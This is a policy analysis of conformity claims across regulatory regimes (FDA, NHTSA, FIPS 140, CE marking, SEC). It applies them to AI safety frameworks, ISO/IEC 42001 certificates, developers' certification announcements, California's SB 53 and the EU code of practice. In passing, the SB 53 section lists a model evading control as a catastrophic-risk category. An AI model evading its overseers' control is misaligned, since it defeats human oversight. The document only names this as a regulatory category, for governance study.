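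The distinction between clearance and approval matters because the FDA clears a device by comparing it with an older one. The older device may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can go back to devices sold before 28 May 1976. A company can therefore obtain clearance without running its own clinical trial, and a new device that is equivalent to a mediocre one may be mediocre too. A doctor who reads "Cleared as substantially equivalent to device P for use U" learns that clearance rested on a comparison, whereas "FDA approved" would suggest that the FDA had weighed the kind of evidence it demands for a heart valve.

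A companion rule on registration, *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (section 807.39 of the Code of Federal Regulations, 1977), provides that registering "does not in any way denote approval of the establishment or its products". Suppose a thermometer's box has "FDA REGISTERED" printed in large letters next to an official-looking seal. The words may be true, but if they create an impression of approval, the seller has misbranded the thermometer. FDA's *Labeling Requirements*, the agency's summary for manufacturers, lists such an impression among the grounds for misbranding.

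Both rules apply to the impression a claim creates, so they are hard to evade through careful wording. According to FDA guidance archived in 2008, a claim can create a false impression by being ambiguous or by omitting relevant facts. Applying the rules therefore requires someone to judge how buyers will read a label, which is harder than checking a number. Some device marketing departs from the terms of clearance despite the rules.

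### Cars: the manufacturer certifies

American car regulation has no equivalent of clearance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lamps and crash protection. In a letter about an accessory for child seats, NHTSA explained that it "does not approve or certify any vehicles or items of equipment", because Congress made manufacturers responsible for certifying their own products. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the manufacturer's "certification" is a first-party declaration of conformity.

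The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* requires a manufacturer to certify to the dealer at delivery that the vehicle complies with the applicable standards, and to show this on a permanently fixed label. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, in exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. It therefore can't protect itself by avoiding tests that might reveal a problem.

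The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification* fixes the label's wording. The manufacturer must state that the vehicle "conforms to all applicable Federal motor vehicle safety standards" as they stood when it was built, and the label gives that date. A reader can therefore tell which editions the claim refers to, and the claim stays true when NHTSA later tightens a standard.

A vehicle manufacturer chooses its own evidence of compliance. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that its published test procedures govern its own compliance testing, and that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that NHTSA can run those procedures on it. The notice superseded a 2016 letter to Google in which NHTSA took the opposite view. This matters for self-driving vehicles because a test that requires someone to press a brake pedal cannot be run on a vehicle without pedals.

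Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, strained this system in July 2022 when it announced that it had certified a self-driving vehicle as compliant with all applicable FMVSS. The vehicle can drive in either direction and has no traditional driving controls. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency's summary of the case, describes Zoox as "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such a vehicle instead of seeking an available exemption.

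NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, so it could question Zoox's certification only after the company had made it. In September 2022 it ordered Zoox to explain its basis for certifying, and Zoox replied in November. In March 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into the process and technical data the company had relied on. The investigation covered 64 vehicles, of which inspectors examined two. In December 2024, almost two and a half years after Zoox announced the certification, NHTSA sent the company a report that listed "multiple apparent noncompliances".

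In June 2025, Zoox applied for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles on public roads. NHTSA granted it on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation the same day. In the exemption letter, NHTSA (2025) required Zoox to obscure or remove any statements that the vehicles "comply with or conform to all applicable FMVSS". Zoox also had to put labels inside and outside each vehicle warning that the vehicle was subject to an exemption, and to tell members of the public about the exemption before they boarded.

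The ban on compliance statements appears in a condition about what the vehicles display, so it most clearly covers words on the vehicles. In its public announcement, NHTSA described the condition more broadly, as covering all statements that the vehicles comply. On either reading, Zoox had to give up the claim of full compliance. The condition did not mention claims that the vehicles were safe or that they met particular standards.

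The case shows that a regulator can challenge a self-certification and get the claim withdrawn. But NHTSA's summary records no penalty and no final decision that the 2022 certification was false, so the case is weak evidence about what a company risks by self-certifying.

Zoox has since obtained a broader exemption. NHTSA (2026) allowed it to manufacture and commercially deploy its vehicle from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 without meeting certain requirements in eight standards, including those for windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to judge that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as a compliant one, a judgement it never makes about an ordinary car. An exempt vehicle may therefore meet fewer requirements than a compliant one but have had more scrutiny from the regulator.

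Labels for vehicles with a temporary exemption also follow a standard form. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (1995), the usual statement of conformity ends with the words "except for Standards Nos.", the numbers and titles of the standards concerned, and the exemption number. The current text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary exemption labels*. The manufacturer can still claim conformity with the other standards, but must list the exceptions in the same sentence.

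### Cryptographic modules: "validated" and "compliant"

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that performs encryption inside a product. US federal agencies need modules that meet FIPS 140, a federal standard whose current version is FIPS 140-3. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which checks modules against the standard.

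In its answers to common questions, NIST gives two everyday words quite different meanings:

- **"Compliant"** means that the vendor itself believes that its product meets FIPS 140-3, without having put it through the programme.
- **"Validated"** means that an accredited laboratory has independently tested the module, the CMVP has verified the testing, and the module has a certificate number.

"Validated" here is unrelated to validation in the ISO/IEC sense. A buyer could not guess the difference between "validated" and "compliant" from ordinary English. If anything, "compliant" sounds stronger, because it seems to describe a result.

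NIST backs the distinction with a strict rule. For federal agencies, unvalidated cryptography "is viewed as providing no protection to the information or data", so data encrypted with it is treated as unencrypted. The rule governs what agencies may rely on. An unvalidated module can still be as strong as a validated one, since a vendor could sell the same code before and after validation. But the rule spares each agency from assessing each vendor's assurances, and it gives vendors a commercial reason to seek validation.

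A product that merely contains a validated module cannot claim to be validated itself, though its vendor may write "FIPS 140-3 Inside". NIST warns that the module's validation gives no assurance that the product uses it correctly. For example, a password manager might encrypt its main database with a validated module but accidentally write the passwords to an unencrypted log file.

NIST's guidance is slightly confusing here, because one answer mentions "compliant" and "Inside" together, as though a vendor with no validated module could use both. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* is stricter. A vendor that uses the programme's logo must add either "validated" or "Inside", along with the certificate number of a validation in NIST's public list. The page also states that validation does not imply endorsement of the product by NIST or its Canadian partner. If a company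 uses the logo without consent, the CMVP asks it to stop and refers the matter to NIST's lawyers if it does not.

The certificate number lets a buyer check the claim. Each entry in the list identifies the validated version and, where it applies, the operating environment. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter that gives the number, and to compare the letter with the entry. If the two do not match, the vendor is not offering a validated solution.

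Even a correct certificate number can mislead if nobody checks the certificate's status. NIST marks certificates as active, historical or revoked. A vendor may not cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. A historical certificate is over five years old or has not kept up with a change in the programme, but the logo rules still allow the vendor to advertise it. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the programme planned to move FIPS 140-2 modules to the historical list after 21 September 2026, after which agencies could use them only in existing systems. A vendor may therefore be allowed to advertise a module as "FIPS 140-2 validated", with a genuine certificate number, even though an agency should not choose it for a new system.

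NIST also has a procedure for technical complaints about a validated module. It removes identifying details from the complaint and sends it to the laboratory that originally tested the module. This means the laboratory reviews its own work, which is not ideal, but the CMVP helps confirm any fault and can remove the certificate from the active list. The CMVP and the laboratory's accrediting body also investigate the laboratory's methods.

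### EU products: standards, declarations and the CE mark

The letters "CE" appear on toys, kettles, machinery and many other products in Europe. The EU product laws behind this marking set "essential requirements", often in general terms. They usually leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request.

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from the presumption of conformity once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Danish Standards' *What is to be CE marked* describes this as a right to assume that the product meets the essential requirements. The presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers, and an authority can still show that a product fails to meet them. Suppose a kettle follows a harmonised standard on electrical safety.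 Its manufacturer can rely on the presumption for electric shock, but would need other evidence for a chemical requirement that the standard did not address.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. In Decision No 768/2008, a template for later product laws, the European Union (2008) said that legislators should word essential requirements precisely enough for people to assess conformity when no harmonised standard exists or the manufacturer chooses not to use one. A manufacturer that makes that choice must explain in its technical documentation how the product meets the law. The decision also provides for objections to a published standard that does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements.

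According to FPS Economy, Belgium's economy ministry, the manufacturer assesses the product against all the applicable legislation and keeps a technical file that authorities can demand to see. The manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and then affixes the CE mark. If the legislation requires outside assessment, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has judged competent and notified to the Commission.

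For many products no notified body is involved. The European Union's template includes internal production control, a procedure in which the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. Danish Standards says that CE marking does not always mean that anyone has tested the product, although an independent body must test some dangerous machines. If a notified body takes part in controlling production, its identification number follows the CE mark, which gives buyers some evidence that an outsider was involved. The manufacturer still signs the declaration.

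Under Article 30 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), a manufacturer that affixes the CE mark "takes responsibility for the conformity of the product with all applicable requirements" of the relevant legislation. Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix it. No authority awards the mark, so "CE approved" is inaccurate. The mark also doesn't show where a product comes from, and Small Business Standards' *CE Marking* notes that it appears on goods made outside the European Economic Area as well.

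Conformity also does not guarantee that a product is safe. The 2008 template contains a separate procedure for "compliant products which present a risk to health and safety", so EU legislators expected some products to meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

The EU protects the mark by reserving it. Article 30 makes it the only marking that attests conformity with the relevant EU legislation, and prohibits other markings likely to mislead people about its meaning or form. Manufacturers may put it only on products for which specific EU legislation provides for it. Member states must set penalties for misuse, which may include criminal sanctions for serious infringements. (The EU's AI Act applies several of these instruments to certain AI systems.)

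### Securities: a compulsory denial

A prospectus is a document that describes an investment to potential buyers. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public normally includes one in a registration statement, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff may review the filing and send comments, and the company may have to amend it. Once the SEC declares the statement "effective", the company can complete its sales.

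This differs in substance from approval, though the two look much alike to an investor. Olshan's *The SEC Warns Prospective Investors to Beware*, a law firm's note, concedes that the difference may be "a matter of semantics". But the SEC's rules mainly require a company to disclose material facts, and the SEC does not decide whether the shares are a good investment. A company with a hopeless business can sell shares if its prospectus makes that clear.

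The SEC tries to prevent confusion by requiring companies to state that it has not approved their securities. Under Regulation S-K, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the outside front cover of the prospectus must say that no federal or state securities commission has "approved or disapproved of the securities" or judged whether the prospectus's disclosures are accurate and adequate. It must also say that "any contrary representation is a criminal offense". The ban comes from the Securities Act of 1933, which makes it unlawful to tell a prospective buyer that an effective registration statement means the SEC has approved the security or found the statement accurate.

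Companies may use the SEC's model sentence or other clear, plain language. State rules can be more rigid. The Illinois Administrative Code's *Statement Required in Prospectuses* requires exact wording in bold capitals of at least 10-point type.

The required wording mentions the securities and the disclosures separately, because an investor who knew that nobody had approved the shares might still suppose that an official had checked the facts. The words "or disapproved" keep the sentence from reading as a warning about one particular company. Since every issuer has to print it, an honest company doesn't look worse than its competitors for admitting that it has no approval. A company that volunteered the same sentence in an unregulated market might well worry about looking worse.

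### What carries over to a safety framework

The following table takes one typical claim from each regime and sets out its five parts.

| Claim | Who speaks | Object | Requirements | Evidence | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "FDA cleared" | The company, reporting an FDA decision | A device, for its stated use | Substantial equivalence to a device on the market | The company's comparison, after FDA review | The company may sell the device but may not imply official approval |
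| Certification label on a car | The manufacturer | One vehicle | Federal standards in effect on its date of manufacture | Chosen by the manufacturer, which must exercise reasonable care | The manufacturer may sell the vehicle; NHTSA can investigate later |
| "FIPS 140-3 validated", with a number | The vendor, reporting a decision by NIST and its Canadian partner | A stated version of a module | FIPS 140-3 | Tests by an accredited laboratory, which the CMVP verifies | Federal agencies may rely on the module while its status allows |
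| CE mark | The manufacturer | A product | All EU legislation that provides for the mark on that product | A technical file, plus a notified body's assessment where the law requires one | The manufacturer may sell across the EU and takes responsibility for conformity |
| Prospectus with the SEC statement | The issuer, as SEC rules require | The securities and the disclosures about them | Disclosure rules | The issuer's own disclosures, which SEC staff may review | Sales may go ahead once the registration is effective; claiming SEC approval is a crime |

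An AI safety framework is a document, so the prospectus is the most useful model. A developer could state on the first page that no authority has approved the framework or checked its accuracy. It would not need a new law or technical standard to do this. The developer would have to update the statement if an authority later approved or rejected part of the framework.

The FDA's rule about impressions could also apply to a document, because it concerns what a reader is likely to conclude, but someone would have to enforce it. A developer can adopt the rule as its own policy, but its marketing staff would then be judging the impression created by their own work.

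The exemption label for cars can be adapted to AI safety frameworks if the requirements are numbered. "Our framework meets standard S, 2026 edition, except clauses 7 and 9" is more informative than "Our framework is aligned with S", and a reader can look up the two clauses. If the requirements are broad principles, there may be nothing definite to list as an exception.

NIST's two terms only partly carry over to AI safety frameworks. A developer can already call its framework "compliant" in NIST's sense if it explains that it is reporting its own belief, but it can't use "validated" that way unless someone runs a programme that tests frameworks against fixed requirements. Such a programme could give each version of a framework a certificate number that reliably identifies the text. Readers would learn less from the number about conduct, because two teams can carry out the same framework very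 differently, whereas every copy of a software module contains the same instructions.

A presumption of conformity can apply to an organisation as well as a product. Under the EU regulation that governs the CE mark, a national accreditation body is presumed to meet the regulation's requirements if it has shown through successful peer evaluation that it conforms to the relevant harmonised standard. Legislators could give AI developers a similar presumption for their risk management procedures, but a developer can't obtain one just by choosing a respected standard.

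Substantial equivalence and the CE mark are poorly suited to AI safety frameworks. The FDA determines substantial equivalence by comparing devices' intended use and technical characteristics. Two frameworks might have almost identical texts but govern models with very different capabilities, so their similarity would be poor evidence that both were adequate. A CE mark on a framework would be unlawful and misleading unless EU legislation provided for one.

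These product-based devices suit the models themselves better. A developer can freeze a version of a model, have a laboratory test it and publish the result under a number that identifies the version. The result would apply only to that version under the test conditions, not to the same model after retraining or with new tools, such as a web browser.

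## Which AI standards can an organisation be certified against?

The certificates that AI developers advertise as evidence of responsible AI are usually for ISO/IEC 42001. This is a management system standard, so the certificate covers an organisation's arrangements for managing AI, within a stated scope. It does not certify that any model is safe or falls below a threshold of dangerous capability.

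### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products or services. A law firm that uses a chatbot can seek certification against it, as can the company that trained the chatbot's model. Each must first determine its role, because the role affects which requirements apply.

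The organisation's leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of their AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals and societies. They then carry out the plan, measure the results and audit their own work. Management reviews the findings, and the organisation corrects whatever fell short. ISO/IEC use the same clause structure in their standards for quality and information security management, so a company that already has one of those management systems can extend it to cover AI.

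The organisation largely determines how demanding this is. It must define its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, since the standard doesn't supply any. ISO/IEC define effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so effectiveness is easier to achieve with a modest plan. No clause sets a capability threshold at which a developer must stop or add protection.

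The organisation also chooses its controls, the measures that limit risks. An annex lists 38 of them, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of AI systems, and the organisation can add its own. It compares its measures with the list and writes a *statement of applicability*, which sets out the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and leaves out. Google Cloud acknowledges on its compliance page for customers, *ISO/IEC 42001*, that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

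One developer could therefore write "test every new model for biological-weapons knowledge before release" into its statement, and an auditor could ask to see the test records. Another developer could leave this test out, though it would need a defensible risk assessment, since an auditor may object if a company has overlooked an obvious risk. Both might still obtain certificates, and their announcements could look identical.

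### From the scope statement to renewal

The organisation begins by writing down the boundaries of its management system. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the "organisation" can be one part of a larger company, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. A developer might put its customer-facing service in scope and leave out the research group that trains the models.

The certifier then audits the system in two stages. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, explains that stage 1 reviews the documents and the system's design, and stage 2 examines whether the system works in practice. The association's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* says that stage 1 typically takes a day or two and stage 2 one to three weeks, depending on the scope. During stage 2, auditors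 interview staff, watch processes and collect records. They work from samples, so they don't see every decision.

Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, requires this separation. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a fuller audit before renewal. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

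A certificate that A-LIGN (2025), a certification firm, issued to the software company Automation Anywhere shows what the process produces. It gives the date of the certification decision, refers to the statement of applicability and describes the scope as the management system "supporting" the company's AI-based automation products. These include features that run on the company's own models and on other suppliers' models. The certificate lists the products only to mark the boundaries of the management system, but a marketing department could easily present them as certified.

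In July 2025, ISO/IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006), which adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 so that certifiers have the competence to assess organisations that develop or use AI. ISO/IEC note that accreditors can use the new standard as a criteria document.

The first certificates are older than this standard. Schellman (2024), an American audit firm, announced in September 2024 that it was the first certifier that ANAB, the US accreditor, had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB therefore had to judge Schellman's competence before ISO/IEC had published the dedicated requirements. This does not invalidate the early certificates, and accreditors can apply the new requirements when certifiers return for their annual audits.

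### When the certifier has no accreditation

An unaccredited certifier can follow both standards fully, but no accreditor has checked whether its auditors understand machine learning or whether it acts against clients who misuse its mark. A foreign buyer also has less reason to accept its certificates, because they fall outside the accreditors' mutual recognition arrangement.

Even a long-established certifier may lack accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. The British Standards Institution (BSI) had been certifying other management systems for decades, but according to CEPA, a think tank, it became the first certifier UKAS accredited for this standard only in January 2026. A reader should therefore check that the accreditation covers AI management systems and was in force on the date of the certificate.

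To do that, the reader needs the certifier's name. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, doesn't give it in its announcement, *ISO 42001*. Yet the company claims that its certificate "validates the security, reliability, and ethical standards of our entire portfolio", which is more than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit could establish even with the best accreditation.

### What a certificate holder may say

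The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 also restricts how certified organisations advertise. A certifier's mark and the text beside it must leave no doubt about what the certifier has certified. Organisations may not put the mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could take as a sign of product conformity. They may state on packaging that they have a certified management system if they name the company, the kind of system, the standard and the certifier, and don't imply that the product is certified. They also may not imply that the certificate covers activities outside its scope.

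ISO advises organisations to cite the full standard, as in "ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certified", instead of writing "ISO certified". ISO does not issue certificates itself, so it does not let companies use its logo to advertise them.

Certifiers add their own conditions. On an energy management certificate for Google, EY CertifyPoint (2026) requires any promotion to keep to the scope and nature of the certification. It assessed only samples, as auditors of AI management also do, so it warns that the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation.

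The certifier has to enforce the rules on advertising. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, or publicise the breach. But the client pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises as a potential threat to impartiality, and a certifier may be reluctant to confront a well-known client over a blog post.

### How developers announce their certificates

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that Schellman, accredited by ANAB, had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001. The announcement's opening sentence is exact, referring to certification "for our AI management system". The headline refers to "certification for responsible AI", and the text then describes independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". This "framework" is presumably the management system, but two paragraphs later Anthropic says the certification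 builds on existing work including its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "governance framework". A hurried reader could conclude that Schellman had certified the safety framework, though Anthropic doesn't claim this.

The announcement doesn't state the scope either, and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard but gives no scope. Anthropic lists the certificate in a support article about its commercial products and refers users of its consumer products to a separate page. None of these sources shows whether the audit covered the teams that evaluate new models for severe risks.

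IBM's announcement shifts more quickly from describing the management system as certified to describing the product as certified. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, first say that the certificate is for the AI management system of Granite, IBM's family of open language models. Their next sentence says that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models", and an IBM vice-president then speaks of "certification for our flagship Granite models". Gauthier and Leist present the result as a reason to trust Granite in high-stakes settings such as healthcare. Schellman, which again did the audit, found no nonconformities in a process that took under three months. This may well reflect good management, but a hospital would still need to know how often Granite gives wrong answers about medicines, which the audit was not designed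 to measure. Schellman also has a duty to police the announcement's wording, yet the announcement quotes its chief executive as "proud to be IBM's partner".

In announcing a certificate that covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, Microsoft refers to "certified AI services" and calls its certifier, Mastermind, "ISO-accredited". ISO does not accredit anyone, and Mastermind's accreditor is the International Accreditation Service, as Microsoft (2025) correctly said in March 2025 when it announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Google has also been inconsistent. Manfra (2024), a Google Cloud vice-president, announced certification "for our AI management system", but on its compliance page Google says that its products, including the Gemini app, "are certified".

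AWS describes its ISO 42001 certificate precisely without making it sound worthless. In its *ISO 42001 FAQs*, AWS says that the certificate covers its "AI management process" for a specified list of services. It names the certifier and the accreditor, and warns customers that they are not certified by association.

The phrases "certified models" and "certified services" are hard to defend on their own under the rules on marks and advertising. They are less misleading in an announcement that names the management system first, but a salesperson or journalist may repeat only the short phrase.

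### "Aligned with NIST"

Companies often cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, alongside ISO/IEC 42001 in their claims, but NIST runs no certification scheme for it. The framework is voluntary guidance that sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST tells users to apply the functions as suits their needs, warns that the suggested actions are not a checklist, and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. The document also carries NIST's usual no-endorsement notice.

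"Aligned with the NIST framework" can therefore mean several things. A company may have adopted the framework's structure, as Microsoft appears to have done in naming govern, map, measure and manage as the four pillars of its responsible AI programme. It may have compared its procedures with NIST's suggestions line by line and recorded the gaps, or hired an outsider to do so. Google Cloud published the results of an assessment by Coalfire, a security firm, against both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, under a headline calling its AI "mature". The assessment is Coalfire's opinion, and NIST had no part in it.

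A private firm could issue its own certificate of alignment with the NIST framework if it first turned the guidance into specific requirements. Readers would need to see those requirements, because the firm, not NIST, would have decided what counted as alignment.

"Aligned" is just as vague when companies apply it to a certifiable standard. BSI, which sells certification, reports that 26% of organisations in its research are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Those steps could range from reading the standard to booking an audit.

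### SOC 2 reports

Technology companies also cite "SOC 2", a report by an accountant under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It covers a service provider's controls over security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months.

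The accountant gives an opinion, which can be qualified if some controls failed. A company with a qualified opinion still has a SOC 2 report, so "We have a SOC 2 report" doesn't tell a customer whether the result was good. The customer has to read it, usually under a confidentiality agreement, because such reports are for restricted use. (Accountants call this work "attestation", but not in the ISO/IEC sense.)

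Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports alongside two ISO certificates under the heading "What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is more careful and uses ticks to show which products are in scope for each "framework". On 28 July 2026, its table for enterprise products had columns for SOC 2 Type 2 and for ISO standards on information security and privacy, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. "Framework" here means a set of audit criteria, so a claim that independent auditors had assessed OpenAI "against applicable frameworks" would not mean they had assessed its Preparedness Framework.

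A SOC 2 report may still be relevant to one part of a safety framework. If the audited controls protect the servers that hold a model's weights, the report is some evidence about the risk of theft, but not about what the model would do for a user.

### Is a management system certificate evidence about a safety framework?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no certifiable standard specifically for frontier AI safety frameworks. The developers' announcements and compliance pages cite standards for AI management, information security and privacy, but none that sets requirements for capability thresholds or halting development. Standards bodies are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition. European adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

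A developer might reply that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful evidence. The promises in a safety framework are more credible when particular people have the job of keeping them. A certifier's auditors have spoken to some of those people and examined their records, and will return within a year, so the certificate provides evidence that the published framework alone does not.

This argument has some force, and a developer could strengthen it by writing the framework's commitments into its management system. If the statement of applicability included "complete the evaluations in our safety framework before each release", an auditor who found that the developer had skipped an evaluation could record a nonconformity. Outsiders could rely on this only if the developer published the scope and the relevant part of the statement.

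But a company can follow its process perfectly while the risk stays high. Suppose a developer's criteria accept a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse. Its staff estimate the chance at 1%, the right manager signs the form, and the company releases the model. The auditor finds everything in order. The paperwork could be just as complete if the criteria allowed 20%. An auditor might question that figure, but the standard sets no limit to compare it with.

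The estimate of 1% could also be wrong. ISO/IEC acknowledge, when defining a control, that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". A filter for dangerous requests may fail against a trick that nobody at the company has tried. The standard requires the organisation to monitor its system and correct the failures it finds, but unnoticed failures leave no record for an auditor to sample.

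The certificate should therefore make a reader more confident that the developer will follow its procedures, but it should barely change their view of whether those procedures are good enough. With ordinary products, complaints and small accidents show managers where their plan was wrong, which partly corrects this weakness. Severe AI risks may give far fewer warnings, so managers may have little chance to correct their procedures before a catastrophe.

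## What do frontier AI laws and codes let a developer claim?

No certifiable standard sets requirements for a frontier AI safety framework, but some laws now do. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a European Union code of practice describes what one should contain. A developer can therefore claim to comply with rules about the framework itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't support. The developer still can't claim that an authority has approved the framework, because neither regime includes approval.

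### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework.

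SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not name any standard or require conformity with one. A developer that wrote that it had adopted the internal audits in ISO/IEC 42001 but not the management reviews would have described its approach without meeting the standard.

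A developer can therefore claim "Our framework describes how we use international standards, as SB 53 requires", but not "Our framework meets the international standards that SB 53 requires", because the law does not require any such standards.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 even if its chatbot gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

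A developer that says "We comply with SB 53" is claiming both that its framework covers the ten required subjects and that it does what the framework describes. Anyone can check the first claim by reading the framework, but outsiders mostly can't check the second. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a compliant one, or fails to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Kodama and Chen (2026) conclude in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff, that the commitments in a framework are now legally binding.

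SB 53 also restricts what developers say. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about how it implements or complies with its framework. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an executive's sincere belief that the framework "meets international standards" might not be enough if nobody had compared the two. (The section on penalties mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the ban faces no penalty under SB 53 itself, though other laws on misleading claims may apply.)

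### Publication without approval

Under SB 53, a developer publishes its framework on its own website. It does not have to submit the framework to an agency, and no agency has to approve it. The California Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of critical safety incidents and receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't require it to judge the quality of those assessments. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, and the Attorney General can sue after a breach.

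American carmakers must make a formal declaration of compliance, but SB 53 does not require one from developers. A developer can accurately write, "We publish this document as our frontier AI framework under SB 53." "California has approved our framework" would be false, and "We have filed our framework with California" would suggest an official procedure that SB 53 does not contain.

A developer that puts its required transparency report inside a larger document, such as a model's system card, "shall be deemed in compliance" with the relevant paragraph of the law. This phrase only settles where the information may appear, and does not support a broader claim of compliance. Developers can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns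 permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 lets a developer meet a federal standard instead of a state requirement only for reporting critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, California's. A developer that wants to use the designated standard declares its intent to the office. California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and any failure to meet them violates state law.

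The developer is declaring what it intends to do, so this isn't a declaration of conformity, and it gives the developer no presumption in its favour. It could make a voluntary federal guideline binding on a company that chose this route. But however strict the federal document was, the company could not cite it as a standard that its safety framework meets, because the designation doesn't cover the framework.

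New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is mostly similar to California's law. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. California's limit falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A company that advertised itself as "registered with New York's financial regulator" would invite readers to mistake registration for approval, as the thermometer box marked "FDA REGISTERED" does. Until the law takes effect, a developer that says "our framework complies with the RAISE Act" can only be claiming that it is ready to comply.

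### What signing the EU code means

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act gives little detail on how to fulfil them, so independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

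The code's safety and security chapter is much more specific than SB 53. Signatories commit to writing a "state-of-the-art" framework and to assessing four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also commit to having independent external evaluators test each new model, unless it is similarly safe to existing models or safer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, notes that signatories must assess their framework at least every twelve months. They also send each update to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days, with a changelog.

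Signing the code is a promise to follow it, and the Commission does not test a company before adding its name to the list. Anthropic's 2025 announcement that it "intends to sign" the code was accurate because the company had decided to sign but had not yet done so. A company that says "We have signed the code" is reporting its promise, while one that says "We adhere to the code" is claiming to keep it.

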